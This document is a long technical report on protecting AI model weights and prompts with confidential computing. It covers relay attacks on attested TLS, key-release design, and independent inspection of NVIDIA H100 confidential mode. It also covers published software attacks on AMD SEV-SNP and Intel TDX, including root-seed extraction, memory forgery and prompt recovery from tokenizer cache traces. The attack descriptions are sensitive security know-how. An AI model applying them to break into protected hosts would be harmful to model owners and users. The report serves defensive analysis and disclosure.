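| Early exporter | None listed | Yes | No | No |
| Server's public key | None listed | No | No | No |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | None listed | Yes | No | No |
| Attestation nonce and server's public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype | No | No | No |
| Attestation nonce, early exporter and server's public key | A withdrawn IETF draft | Yes | No | No |
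| New value proposed by Sardar and colleagues | None | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the seven existing methods prevented relay attacks. The flaw is listed as CVE-2026-33697 in the public vulnerability catalogue, with a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. *SC Media* called it a "diversion attack", but Sardar uses that term for a separate, earlier flaw, which the new model treats as already fixed.

The difficulty of the attack depends on what the evidence contains. If it contains only the client's TLS nonce, the attacker just has to forward that number. If it contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key. Sardar and colleagues point out that the key could leak through a software flaw, or that someone outside the CVM could have a copy because the operator supplies it at runtime. The second possibility is more worrying, because an attacker who can extract a private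 key from inside a CVM can probably read other secrets there too, in which case the relay adds less risk than the severity score suggests.

The evidence for the flaw in the protocol designs is strong. The models are public, other IETF participants have reproduced the results, and the paper passed peer review for a security conference. Sardar and colleagues did not take data from any real system and have withheld their exploit code, so their work does not show that anyone has lost a key this way.

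### Attesting after the handshake

The proposed fix is to finish the TLS handshake first and attest afterwards. TLS has an exporter function that lets both ends of a completed connection compute the same extra key from their shared secrets. The CVM includes a value derived from this key in its evidence, and the client compares that value with its own. In a relay attack, the client has one connection to the attacker, and the attacker has another to the genuine CVM. The two exporter values therefore differ, and the client rejects the evidence before sending anything secret.

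The main technical finding of *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, 2026), an e-mail to the IETF's TLS group, is the lack of a binding through exporters. Sardar adds that attestation inside the handshake is unnecessary complexity, because long-lived connections need repeated attestation anyway. He is also an author of the draft standard for the post-handshake method, and he says that he and his colleagues believe it can protect the application key. The published results prove that the alternatives fail, but they don't prove that the post-handshake method works. The reasoning behind it is simple and convincing, though an implementation could still get the details wrong.

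As a second safeguard, the CVM can generate a key pair and put a hash of the public key in its CPU quote. The key service then encrypts the model's key so that only the matching private key can decrypt it. A relay could forward the encrypted key but not read it, as long as the private key never leaves the CVM. NVIDIA's description of key release mentions only "a secure channel", so a model owner has to find out which of these methods its key service uses.

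Most of the affected developers have accepted the findings. Sardar and colleagues first reported the flaw to a vendor in October 2025. Cocos AI described the attack publicly in February 2026 and published a security advisory in March. Privasys, which maintains two modified TLS libraries, acknowledged in July that both had the flaw. The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, declared its prototype vulnerable and archived it the same month. The main IETF draft was withdrawn, and Edgeless Systems published its own advisory on July 29.

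Sardar's list of replies, current to mid-August, has no entry for Meta. The security firm Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system earlier without finding the relay attack, but its reviewers did not use formal methods. Two other IETF drafts combine attestation during the handshake with attestation after it, but Sardar argues that the part inside the handshake remains vulnerable. He also cites Germany's federal security office, the BSI, in support, but the statement he quotes is about a broader question. In it, the BSI says that confidential computing alone cannot meet the requirements of digital sovereignty.

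### What a valid result proves

If every check passes and the connection ends in the right place, the model owner knows that Intel and NVIDIA made the chips, that the GPU runs firmware NVIDIA has published, and that the CVM started from the approved image. Intel's sample result for two Blackwell GPUs lists the individual findings: debugging is off, secure boot is on, the nonce matches, and the measurements agree with the reference values. A single true-or-false field gives the overall result for all the GPUs in a request, up to eight.

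The CPU's launch measurement covers only the start of the CVM. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes how this affects Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs in packages called containers. The company treats a whole server node as one CVM and starts containers on it after launch. Two groups of containers on the same node therefore have identical attestations even if they run different programs, and one could fetch the other's keys. To prevent this, Confidential AI adds separate proof of each workload's identity. In its design, a container with the right program but different startup options can obtain the encrypted weights but not the key.

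Attestation also does not show where a machine is or who has it. The GPU's evidence identifies the individual chip, but an H100 would give the same result in an attacker's workshop as in a guarded data center. In the workshop, the attacker could try the physical attacks on server memory that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models. A provider could give the tenant a list of the chips installed in a particular building, but the tenant would have to trust the list or send someone to inspect the machines.

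Software with a correct hash can still be unsafe, because the comparison only detects differences from the approved version. If the approved version has a serious flaw, its hash will still match. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes vulnerable code inside the CVM, applications that log users' data, and malicious images supplied by the model owner. The check can also omit components, such as control software for NVSwitch, the chip that connects GPUs within a server.

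The exclusion of malicious images matters most to the people who send prompts. The model owner approves the image, so a successful attestation shows users that the program the owner chose is running, but not that it handles their data properly. NVIDIA suggests source review, outside audits or reproducible builds for services that process sensitive data. A reproducible build lets an outsider compile the published source code and check that it produces the same program, which ties the hash to code that people can read.

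### Who must be trusted instead of the owner

Attestation replaces trust in the infrastructure owner with trust in several other organisations. NVIDIA has the largest role, because it certifies the chips, signs the firmware, publishes the reference values and decides which certificates to revoke. Someone who controlled the relevant signing keys could approve malicious firmware and publish matching reference values, and an ordinary verifier would not detect it. Intel or AMD has a similar role for the CPU. Attestation also depends on the chips' own signing keys staying secret, since laboratory attacks have shown that an attacker with a stolen key can forge evidence.

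All of these signatures can be trusted only if their cryptography is sound. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the US post-quantum standards. They did not name the affected algorithms, so it is unknown whether the weaknesses affect attestation signatures.

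The model owner also depends on online services. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* lists three: one for reference values, one for certificate revocation, and the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, which can carry out the whole GPU check and return a signed result. Intel's attestation service, Intel Trust Authority, checks the CPU quote itself and by default forwards the GPU evidence to NVIDIA. If NVIDIA's service is down, Intel Trust Authority returns an error, and the nonce can expire during a long delay. A CVM that restarts during such an outage may be unable to get its key even though nothing is wrong with the server.

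Using these services also reveals some information about the tenant. NVIDIA states in a privacy notice that it collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity when it provides attestation, so it can see which GPUs request attestation and from which addresses. It does not need the weights or prompts to provide attestation.

Model owners can run the GPU verifier themselves. NVIDIA's *Integration Options* compares NVIDIA's remote service with a local verifier and with Trust Outpost, which customers install on their premises. NVIDIA rates the remote service highest for security and lowest for local control. That ranking assumes that NVIDIA is trustworthy, and a model owner with different concerns could reasonably rank the options differently.

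Running the verifier locally reduces the dependence on NVIDIA but does not end it. NVIDIA advertises "zero network dependencies after setup" for the local option, but Intel writes that a local verifier used with its service still gets all its reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation*, Trust Outpost stores copies of this information, so it suits isolated networks. A verifier that relies on stored copies will miss any revocation issued since its last update, so the model owner has to weigh independence from NVIDIA against up-to-date information.

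In the procedure that Gu and colleagues reconstructed, the GPU verifier runs locally, inside the CVM. A dishonest host could replace it with a program that always reports success, so the model owner can rely on the verifier's result only after checking the CPU quote and confirming that the image contains the approved verifier.

### When the cloud provider runs the verifier or the key service

Many tenants would find it convenient to let their cloud provider run the verifier. The key service then receives a statement signed by the provider instead of checking the hardware's evidence directly. A dishonest provider could declare that an ordinary virtual machine had passed, so the tenant would again depend on the provider's honesty. The tenant can avoid this by getting the original evidence and checking it independently, because the provider cannot forge Intel's or NVIDIA's signatures without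 those companies' keys or a chip's own key.

Control of the key service is even more dangerous. If the provider can use the stored key or change the release policy, it can decrypt the weights without attesting anything. An outsider who takes over the tenant's cloud account could do the same, as in the scenario from Pattern Labs and Anthropic. NVIDIA's threat model explicitly excludes a compromised attestation or key-release administrator. By default, it also separates responsibility for releasing keys from responsibility for running the host machines.

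The reference values need the same separation. For containers, NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* has the platform operator and the supplier of the confidential computing software register the expected measurements together. If the infrastructure owner could register values alone, it could add the hash of an image that copies the weights to an outside address. The processor would measure that image correctly, the signatures would be genuine and the key service would release the key. The model owner should therefore approve every entry, or sign the list and have the verifier reject unsigned changes.

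A provider can also host the key service without being able to read its keys by running it in a CVM, as in Confidential AI's design. The model owner attests the key service before depositing the key, and the key service then attests each machine that requests it. The first check is critical, so the model owner has to use a verifier that the provider does not control. If the provider could replace the key service's software and still pass attestation, it could install a version that hands over the key, so the model owner also needs a say over updates.

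## What independent inspection of the hardware found

A tenant can use attestation to confirm that the GPU runs firmware NVIDIA has published, but not that the firmware protects the workload as NVIDIA describes. Gu and colleagues at IBM Research and Ohio State University made the most thorough public attempt to check this, which they presented at the MLSys conference in 2026. They found no way for the host to read weights or prompts, though they could not examine the closed software that handles the weights. The host can still watch some of the messages that organise the GPU's work, and may be able to interfere with them.

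### Why outsiders can see so little

NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver, the part of the GPU driver that runs inside the operating system, and of nvTrust, a set of tools for attestation and for configuring confidential mode. It releases CUDA only as compiled programs. The firmware of the GPU's security processors runs inside the chip, where researchers cannot monitor it directly. NVIDIA has not publicly documented what each of the GPU's control registers does, and the open code mentions only a few of them.

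NVIDIA's open driver exposes only part of the code to inspection. When NVIDIA released it, Hector Martin, a developer of the Asahi Linux operating system, pointed out that the company had moved most of the old driver's code into firmware. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's moved most of the code to firmware*, the open part interacts with this closed firmware, which still performs most of the driver's functions.

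NVIDIA's patents give more technical detail than its white papers, but in broad legal language meant to cover many possible designs. They also conflict with a 2023 talk in which NVIDIA's engineers said the Foundation Security Processor sets up confidential mode and performs attestation. The patents assign both jobs to the Secure Processor (SEC2). Outsiders cannot say for certain which processor does these jobs, though Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA moved them from one to the other as the design evolved. They note that the difference doesn't affect security, because a tenant has to trust both processors anyway.

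### How the researchers worked

Gu and colleagues inferred what the closed parts do from the messages those parts exchange with the open ones. They modified the open driver to log the commands it sent to the GPU and the GPU's replies. The commands are numeric codes, so they extracted the codes for 1,588 commands from NVIDIA's developer software to translate the log. CUDA relies on OpenSSL, an open-source cryptography library, so they substituted a modified copy that recorded each encryption and decryption. They also used the hypervisor to copy the contents of shared memory, which showed them what a dishonest host would see.

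Most of this recording took place inside the confidential virtual machine (CVM), which a real attacker on the host could not access. It shows how the system works, but only the memory copies and a scan of the GPU's registers are direct evidence of what the host can read.

The test server had two AMD processors with SEV-SNP and eight H100s, but its configuration allowed only one GPU per CVM. The researchers used driver versions 550 and 570, which NVIDIA has since replaced. They did not test an Intel server, several GPUs working together or a newer GPU generation. NVIDIA's notes for release 580 describe the same kind of bounce buffer on Blackwell, so much of the design is probably the same, but it is unknown whether Blackwell has the same leaks.

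### What the register scan found

Gu and colleagues wrote a program that read the host's whole 16-megabyte window onto the GPU's control registers four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads in all. They ran it on two H100s, one in normal mode and one in confidential mode.

| Result of the read | Normal mode | Confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| Non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% (1,042 fields) |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
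| Error | 80.25% | 0.19% |

The number of control register fields that returned a non-zero value fell from about 333,000 in normal mode to 1,042 in confidential mode. This is a reduction of 99.7%, so the firewall clearly works against reads. The researchers' conference slides give the share of control registers hidden as 99.78%, which overstates the effect because most of those addresses also returned an error or a zero in normal mode.

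The remaining 1,042 fields are harder to assess. Many may be harmless, because the host needs some registers to manage the card. Gu and colleagues identified the purpose of one group, which the driver uses to find the GPU's latest error report. They ask NVIDIA to explain what the exposed fields do and why the host needs them.

A zero is also ambiguous, because it can mean that the firewall is hiding a register or that no register exists at that address. The program only read the registers, so it could not show whether the host can still write to some of them. Cybersecurity Help's *SB2025030619* (2025) describes a flaw in the startup firmware of eight-GPU Hopper boards that let an administrator write to an unsupported register and cause a denial of service. The bulletin rates the flaw low in severity, and a patch is available.

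### Six paths between the CPU and the GPU

Data and commands travel between the CVM and the GPU along six paths, each with its own format and protection. NVIDIA added these protections to older mechanisms so that existing programs would keep working, which made the system more complex.

| Path | What it carries | What the host can see or change | Weights or prompts exposed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU System Processor (GSP) | Management commands and replies | Plaintext headers and queue pointers | No |
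| Memory transfers with the GSP | Small blocks of data | Timing that separates large transfers from small ones | No |
| Memory faults | Error reports | A pointer that moves when a fault occurs | No |
| Unified memory | Commands that move and map memory | Setup commands, queue pointers and completion signals | No |
| Memory wiping | Commands to erase released memory | The commands and completion signals | No |
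| CUDA | Weights, prompts, answers and GPU programs | Unknown | None found, but the code is closed |

The driver manages the GPU by exchanging messages with the GSP through two queues in shared memory. It encrypts each message's content but leaves the header and a table of the queues' memory addresses in plaintext. A host has to find this table in the CVM's memory before it can read the headers.

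The table is easy to find because its first entry is its own address. The host can check whether the number at the start of each 4,096-byte page equals the page's address. The test machine had 64 gigabytes of memory, or about 17 million pages, which a program can check quickly. The table then leads to the queues and to the pointers that show which message is next. Each message's header includes a sequence number and the number of slots the message occupies. According to Gu and colleagues, a message that occupies more than one slot often reveals its command type.

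The host can also change the pointers. Gu and colleagues warn that this could make the GSP repeat, skip or reorder commands, which would partly undermine the workload's integrity, but they do not show it producing a wrong result. If the GSP counts messages as the GPU's copy engines do, a repeated or reordered command would fail its authentication check, and the attack would only interrupt the work. They recommend encrypting the headers and pointers as well.

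**Memory transfers with the GSP.** Gu and colleagues timed 4,394 transfers of 8 to 4,096 bytes over the life of a CVM. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 256 bytes or less. Size made little difference among the small ones because most of the time went into sending the command. A host that timed the transfers could therefore tell large ones from small ones, but the encryption would still hide their contents. The researchers suggest making every transfer take the same time or adding random delays.

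**Memory faults.** A fault occurs when a program tries to use memory it shouldn't, for example by writing beyond the end of an array. Gu and colleagues wrote a program that caused faults on purpose and traced the resulting reports. The GSP encrypts each report before placing it in shared memory, but the host can see a pointer move when a new report arrives, so it learns that a fault has occurred. They consider the risk low because faults are rare.

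**Unified memory.** The driver signs the commands that tell SEC2 to set up the protected channels, but does not encrypt them. The commands reveal little because they follow a fixed pattern and contain no secrets.

However, nothing protects the pointers that tell SEC2 where to find the setup commands. A host could redirect SEC2 to its own commands, but SEC2 would reject them because the host cannot produce a valid signature. Gu and colleagues classed this attack as denial of service in an earlier version of the study. In the 2026 version, they describe it as a partial loss of integrity but again give no example of the GPU computing a wrong result.

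SEC2 erases released memory in chunks and reports its progress through semaphores, small values in shared memory that signal when a task is finished. SEC2 can decrypt data but cannot encrypt it, and the semaphores are unprotected, so the host can alter them.

A forged signal might cause the driver to treat memory as erased when SEC2 had not erased it. Gu and colleagues did not test this. The old data would still be in the protected region, where the host cannot reach it, so the main risk would probably be that another program in the same CVM could read it.

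Most of what a tenant wants to protect travels through CUDA. The researchers wrote a small program that reserved GPU memory, copied data into it and ran a computation. With their modified OpenSSL library, they saw CUDA use session keys that the driver and GPU had established. This is good evidence that CUDA encrypts data before it leaves the CVM.

CUDA also has to protect the programs that run on the GPU, their arguments and launch settings, and the queues that hold commands. In normal mode, for example, the CPU writes a program's arguments, which include the addresses of its data, to the GPU in plaintext. CUDA must use another method in confidential mode, but the researchers could not see which.

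### How serious the leaks are

Gu and colleagues summarize in their slides that confidential mode "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". The leaks they demonstrated reveal when the driver sends a command, roughly what kind it is, whether a transfer is large and when a fault occurs. An attacker could not reconstruct the 16-gigabyte file of weights from this information alone, but combining it with other measurements could help them infer what a workload is doing.

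The findings on tampering are less settled. Gu and colleagues showed that the host can reach pointers and signals that the driver and the GPU rely on. They neither demonstrated nor ruled out that the host could use them to change a model's answers undetected.

Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but they do not describe its response. As of August 2026, NVIDIA's public list of people who have reported vulnerabilities did not include them. NVIDIA may consider the leaks acceptable limits of the design, or it may still be working on them. It has changed one of the mechanisms they examined. Older drivers signed wiping commands with a key also used for other purposes, while newer ones have two keys just for wiping. The second key was still unused, and Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA may eventually use it to encrypt the commands.

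### What closed firmware can hide

Researchers can test how the GPU responds to particular actions by the host, but they cannot try every action, so they would miss a hidden command that opened the protected region unless they happened to send it. A tenant also cannot confirm that SEC2 erases all keys and memory at a reset. Gu and colleagues could not determine how SEC2 receives and updates its own firmware.

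The key exchange has a similar problem. If the firmware chose a predictable private value for the GPU, someone who had recorded the exchange could calculate all the working keys and decrypt the traffic. The messages would look normal, and attestation would still succeed.

Ordinary mistakes are more likely than a deliberate back door. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23301* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes one such mistake in NVIDIA's HGX and DGX servers. A misconfiguration in the GPU's startup firmware could let an attacker set an unsafe level of debugging access. The entry lists denial of service as the possible result and rates the severity as medium. Faults in debugging controls deserve particular attention because those controls let engineers see inside a running chip.

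A second inspection ran into the same limits. *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), by the Greek security company CENSUS, covers H100s paired with Intel processors on Google Cloud. CENSUS found that the main attestation steps worked as expected. It calculated some of the expected hashes of the CVM's startup software and matched them with the evidence from the running machine. But it could not independently verify the firmware that attestation depends on, and it criticised how much the process relies on trusting the vendors.

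### The case for secrecy and the moves toward review

There are reasonable arguments for keeping firmware closed. Publishing the code would reveal details of the chip's design that competitors could use. It would also help attackers look for flaws, and a cloud provider may need a long time to update all its servers once someone finds one. The company can still scrutinize closed code seriously. In its list, NVIDIA credits its own offensive security team, whose job is to attack the company's products, with finding 47 vulnerabilities across all kinds of products from 2022 to 2025.

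The disadvantage is that customers must trust the quality of this internal work, even though confidential computing is meant to reduce how much they must trust others. Secrecy also offers little protection against a well-funded attacker who can obtain the code or work out what it does. The case against publishing the firmware is much stronger than the case against showing it to independent reviewers who agree to keep it confidential.

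The Open Compute Project, an industry group that develops data center hardware, has a scheme for such reviews called S.A.F.E., in which an outside company examines the firmware and publishes a short report. According to Microsoft, AMD was one of the first companies to prototype such a report, for its MI300X GPU. NVIDIA does not appear to have published one for its GPUs. NCC Group, which has written a guide to the process, says that products do not pass or fail. The report shows only that someone reviewed the firmware in a standard way, so a tenant would need to read the findings.

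Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* reports that the H100 was independently validated at Level 2 of FIPS 140-3, a US government cryptography standard with four levels. Validation includes checking that a product implements approved algorithms correctly and manages its keys properly. It does not establish that the firewall blocks every route into the protected region or that CUDA encrypts everything it should.

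NVIDIA is also a founding member of Caliptra, along with AMD, Google and Microsoft. The project is developing an open-source root of trust, the part of a chip that starts first and anchors its identity and measurements. CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025) lists GPUs among the intended uses and promises a public specification, hardware design and firmware. In December 2025, ABI Research wrote that none of the vendors had announced a product line that used it. Caliptra would let outsiders inspect the first step in a GPU's startup, but NVIDIA would still have to publish the GSP and SEC2 firmware separately.

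## Laboratory attacks that need only software

Most published software attacks on confidential computing target the processor that runs the confidential virtual machine (CVM), not the GPU. They still matter for GPU workloads because the CVM handles the plaintext, holds the session keys and configures the GPU. A host that can read the CVM's memory can use those keys to decrypt traffic it has recorded from the bounce buffer, and a host that can write to that memory can send the GPU altered commands with valid authentication tags. Researchers quoted by SecurityWeek about their memory-interposer attack call CVMs the trust anchor of NVIDIA's GPU protection.

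According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's technology, a hostile hypervisor can still choose which physical memory a CVM occupies, pause and resume the CVM, inject interrupts and control the devices that the CVM uses.

### The root seed of AMD's Milan processors

In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) used only software to extract the secret from which an AMD EPYC Milan chip derives its attestation keys. Milan is the third generation of AMD's EPYC server processors and the first with SEV-SNP.

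AMD gives each chip a secret 256-bit number, the root seed, and stores it in tiny fuses on the chip. A separate security processor derives from it the key that signs attestation reports. AMD wanted tenants to be able to tell reports made under old, flawed firmware from reports made under new firmware, so the derivation includes the firmware's security version, a number from 0 to 255. In simplified form, the chip starts with the root seed and applies a hash function *H* once for each step down:

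*s*₂₅₅ = root seed

*s*ᵥ₋₁ = *H*(*s*ᵥ)

Firmware at version 20 receives *s*₂₀. It can compute *s*₁₉ and all earlier values, but not *s*₂₁, because reversing a hash function is impractical. An attacker who takes over version 20 can therefore sign as version 20 or older, and a tenant who insists on version 21 is safe. An attacker with the root seed can compute the whole chain, including the keys of versions that AMD has not yet released.

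The attack combines two flaws. One is in the boot code, which AMD cannot change after manufacture. On Milan, the signature check covers the encrypted firmware but not the result of decrypting it, and Shen and Qin used this to run their own code on the security processor. AMD had disclosed the flaw in 2021 with few details and raised the firmware's version number in response. This worked for a while, because an attacker could still reinstall the old firmware and take it over but received only the old version's seed.

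The second flaw removed this limit. The hardware stops software that runs later from reading the fuses that hold the root seed, but not from writing to them. Shen and Qin found two independent ways to learn the seed by writing to fuses. Researchers had previously obtained such seeds by disturbing a chip's supply voltage, which usually requires opening the server. The new attack needs control of the host and of the memory chip that stores its firmware, and an infrastructure owner can get both through the baseboard management controller.

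To steal the 16-gigabyte model, the host starts an ordinary virtual machine and connects a genuine H100 to it. It then writes a CPU report that lists the approved image, current firmware and the verifier's fresh nonce, and signs it with a key derived from the stolen seed. The GPU's evidence is authentic. Both checks succeed, the key service releases the model's decryption key, and the host reads the weights from unprotected memory.

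Firmware updates do not restore trust in these chips. The boot flaw is permanent, and nothing on Milan prevents the owner from reinstalling the old firmware. The seed is fixed too, so someone who has extracted it once can sign reports as any later firmware version, even after updating the server. Requiring the latest firmware therefore does not protect a tenant on Milan, because the attacker can forge the version number in the report.

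Shen and Qin reported the first step to AMD in January 2026 and the second on April 8. AMD replied on April 29 that its internal expert "doesn't believe any action is necessary", because the second step depends on the first and the first exploits a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. The second step does depend on the first, but AMD's reply doesn't address the main problem, which is that the new attack defeats the chain of versions that AMD's remedy for the old flaw relied on.

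Attestation also doesn't show where a chip is, which matters more once an attacker has its keys. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a second signature from a security chip that the cloud provider certifies. A forged report sent from an attacker's workshop would lack this signature. The scheme relies on the provider to guard its own buildings, so it would help against outsiders but not a dishonest provider. The prototype runs on Intel TDX, and SEV-SNP does not yet offer all the measurements the scheme needs.

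### Which processors accompany confidential GPUs

The best-known public clouds with confidential H100 machines do not run them on Milan. Microsoft Azure introduced its machines with Genoa, AMD's next generation, which uses the Zen 4 design. Google Cloud introduced its own with Intel processors and TDX, the combination that CENSUS examined. A smaller provider could still pair Milan with an H100, since Milan supports SEV-SNP.

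According to Shen and Qin, Zen 4 and Zen 5 chips also check the decrypted firmware, so the first step of the attack fails on them. The experiments covered only Milan, so they don't show whether the fuses on these newer chips are protected against writing. An attacker who found another way to run code on a newer security processor might be able to repeat the second step.

A tenant who rents a Genoa machine is still at risk if its key-release policy accepts any genuine AMD processor, because the host can answer the challenge with a forged report from a Milan chip kept elsewhere. AMD has a separate certificate chain for each processor generation, so the tenant can prevent this by accepting only the generation it has rented. A tenant whose provider offers only Milan has no equivalent precaution.

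### Breaking into newer AMD machines

Azure's choice of Genoa avoids the Milan attack but not the others. In *Staleus*, Schlüter and Shinde (2026) used only control of the hypervisor to gain full read and write access to CVMs on one Zen 4 and one Zen 5 processor.

Schlüter and Shinde's attack relies on AMD's security processor sharing main memory with the ordinary processor cores. The cores keep recently used data in caches, so the copy in main memory may be out of date, and the security processor normally checks the caches before it reads. Schlüter and Shinde found a setting that lets the hypervisor turn this check off. The security processor then works with stale data, and a later write from a cache can overwrite what it has stored. They used this to forge the protected record that contains the CVM's policy, and switched on debugging for a CVM whose owner had forbidden it. Debugging gives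 the host access to all of the CVM's memory. The attack succeeded every time and required no particular program inside the CVM.

*Mior*, made public in November 2026, attacks SEV-SNP during start-up, when the security processor fills in the table of page ownership. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), a team at ETH Zurich redirected these writes to the memory of a graphics card it controlled. The security processor detected no error, but part of the real table stayed uninitialized, including the entry that protects the table itself. The team then read and changed a CVM's memory in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, it copied a harmless machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's attestation reports described the harmless image.

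The attacker also needs control of the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server. A cloud provider has that control, and AMD's threat model treats the BIOS as untrusted. The researchers' page, *Mior* (2026), therefore classifies the attack as software-only, even though it uses an extra card.

*Staleus* and *Mior* are two of four related attacks on the network that connects the parts of an AMD processor. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde used an earlier attack from this group to read and write CVM memory and forge attestation reports. The fix for that attack did not stop *Mior*, which has a different cause. AMD can repair each of these flaws, but the discovery of four in quick succession suggests that a hostile host can misuse other settings of the internal network.

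Other attacks extract smaller amounts of data. SEV-SNP encrypts the same data differently at different addresses, but the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. The hypervisor can also move encrypted pages, which the processor re-encrypts for their new address. *Heracles* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, 2025) used these two properties to test guesses about a page's contents, and recovered kernel memory, cryptographic keys and passwords.

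*SKYFALL* exploits data left in the processor's cache. When a hypervisor deliberately makes a CVM fail to start, the processor has already loaded part of the CVM's saved state and does not clear it. Researchers from ETH Zurich and Google recovered register values and a disk-encryption key this way. To get the key, they changed the test machine's kernel so that it paused at the right moment. The Hacker News reports the team as saying that in a real attack the hypervisor could instead step through the program until the key appeared.

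### Breaking into Intel machines

Single-stepping a program means interrupting it after every instruction. The host cannot see the data, but it can observe which path the program takes, and in carelessly written cryptographic code that path can depend on the key. Intel added a countermeasure to TDX and strengthened it in version 1.5.06 of the TDX module, which stopped all the single-stepping attacks known at the time.

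*TDXploit* made single-stepping attacks possible again. The attack uses a second CVM, controlled by the attacker on the same machine, to learn the countermeasure's internal state, then predicts and manipulates its behavior. Stepping was more than 99.99% accurate, which is higher than with no countermeasure at all. Each step took 3.7 milliseconds, so the victim would execute only about 270 instructions per second, and a host would use the method on a short, well-chosen piece of code.

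The researchers tested it on ECDSA signatures in OpenSSL. Servers also use ECDSA keys in TLS, and an attacker who stole one could carry out some of the relay attacks on attested TLS. Google's review of TDX 1.5 describes the countermeasures against single-stepping as defence in depth, an extra barrier behind the main protections.

Live migration moves a running CVM to another server. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes a flaw that let a compromised destination host turn an ordinary CVM into a debuggable one during the move, after its owner had checked the attestation and sent it confidential data. The host could then read all the CVM's private memory. A tenant with a GPU has little reason to allow migration, because the GPU cannot resume an encrypted session without a reset. A key service that runs in a CVM without a GPU could be more exposed,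 but its owner can avoid the problem by not making the CVM migratable.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | Where researchers confirmed it | State of the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milan root seed | Control of the host and its stored firmware | AMD EPYC 7413 | None for existing chips |
| *Staleus* | Control of the hypervisor | AMD EPYC 9124 and 9135 | AMD advisory, CVE-2025-54509 |
| *FABRICKED* | Control of the host's software | AMD Zen 5 | AMD patches for Zen 3, 4 and 5 |
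| *Mior* | Control of the hypervisor and BIOS, and a PCIe device | AMD EPYC 9135 | Security firmware dated August 2026, platform firmware planned for December |
| *SKYFALL* | Control of the hypervisor | AMD EPYC | Microcode dated August 2026, platform firmware planned for November |
| *Heracles* | Control of the hypervisor | AMD SEV-SNP | Ciphertext hiding should block it where available |
| *TDXploit* | Control of the hypervisor and a second CVM | Intel TDX | Unclear |
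| TDX migration flaw | Control of the destination host | Intel TDX 1.5 | Intel advisory, CVE-2025-30513 |

Ciphertext hiding is an optional AMD feature that stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a CVM's memory. The attack in *Heracles* requires reading this ciphertext, but the one in *Mior* worked with the feature switched on.

### Who installs the patch

For most of these flaws, the chip maker has issued or scheduled a fix. The model owner can check for it in the attestation report, which includes the version of the security firmware and microcode, and refuse to release the key to a machine below the fixed version. This works as long as AMD raises the version number with the fix and no one has the chip's root seed. Tom's Hardware advises customers to ask their provider whether it has installed the firmware against *Fabricked*, but that is a weaker check because the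 provider is the party that confidential computing is supposed to guard against.

Fixes take time to reach servers. Researchers reported *Fabricked* to AMD in August 2025, and the public advisory followed in April 2026. The Hacker News reports that AMD planned to give server makers the platform firmware for *Mior* in December 2026, a month after the attack became public. Server makers then have to turn it into BIOS updates, and cloud providers have to restart their machines to install them. Until the updates are installed, a model owner must either accept the flaw or keep its model off the affected machines.

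Processor flaws also differ from leaks that the makers never promised to prevent. AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* classifies a hypervisor's access to an undocumented setting as a flaw, and AMD released mitigations. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* describes attacks in which a hypervisor gets information about a CVM through the features that measure and divide cache and memory bandwidth. It places these attacks outside SEV-SNP's threat model, so a tenant should not expect a patch for such leaks.

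### Reading prompts from memory accesses

The attack most directly relevant to users of language models exploits one of these excluded leaks. Before a model processes a prompt, a program called the tokenizer splits the text into tokens by looking up pieces of it in a table. The tokenizer normally runs on the CPU, even when the model runs on a GPU. The text determines which parts of the table the tokenizer reads, so someone who can see the addresses of those reads can work out the text.

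*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) did this from the host of an Intel TDX machine. TDX prevents the host from watching page accesses in the traditional way, so the attack combines TDX's own page-management functions with measurements of the processor's cache to find which 64-byte line of memory the CVM has touched. The attacker first sends its own prompts to locate the table's entries. Their layout stays the same until the program restarts, so the attacker can then decode other people's prompts, each from a single trace.

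The CVM's memory stayed encrypted, and the victim's software was unmodified. *OTRO* (2026), which proposes a defence, reports that the reconstructed prompts were more than 90% similar to the originals across several model families. GPU confidential mode does not prevent the leak, which happens before the prompt reaches the GPU.

Hornetz and colleagues suggest several defences. A program in the CVM could watch for the unusual rates of page faults and cache misses that the attack causes. Intel could change how its cache hardware labels data from different CVMs. The tokenizer can also use oblivious memory, which makes the sequence of addresses independent of the data. *OTRO* applies this technique to the tokenizer's table. Oblivious memory is the most practical of the three for a service that needs protection now, because the model owner can build it into the image without waiting for Intel.

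AMD's response to *TDXRay* implies that its customers should not assume they are safe either. AMD says in its bulletin that the paper reveals no new vulnerability in AMD products, because the techniques are already known, documented and out of scope for SEV-SNP. It advises developers to write code whose timing and memory accesses do not depend on secrets. This has been standard practice in cryptography for years, but few tokenizer developers have had a reason to adopt it.

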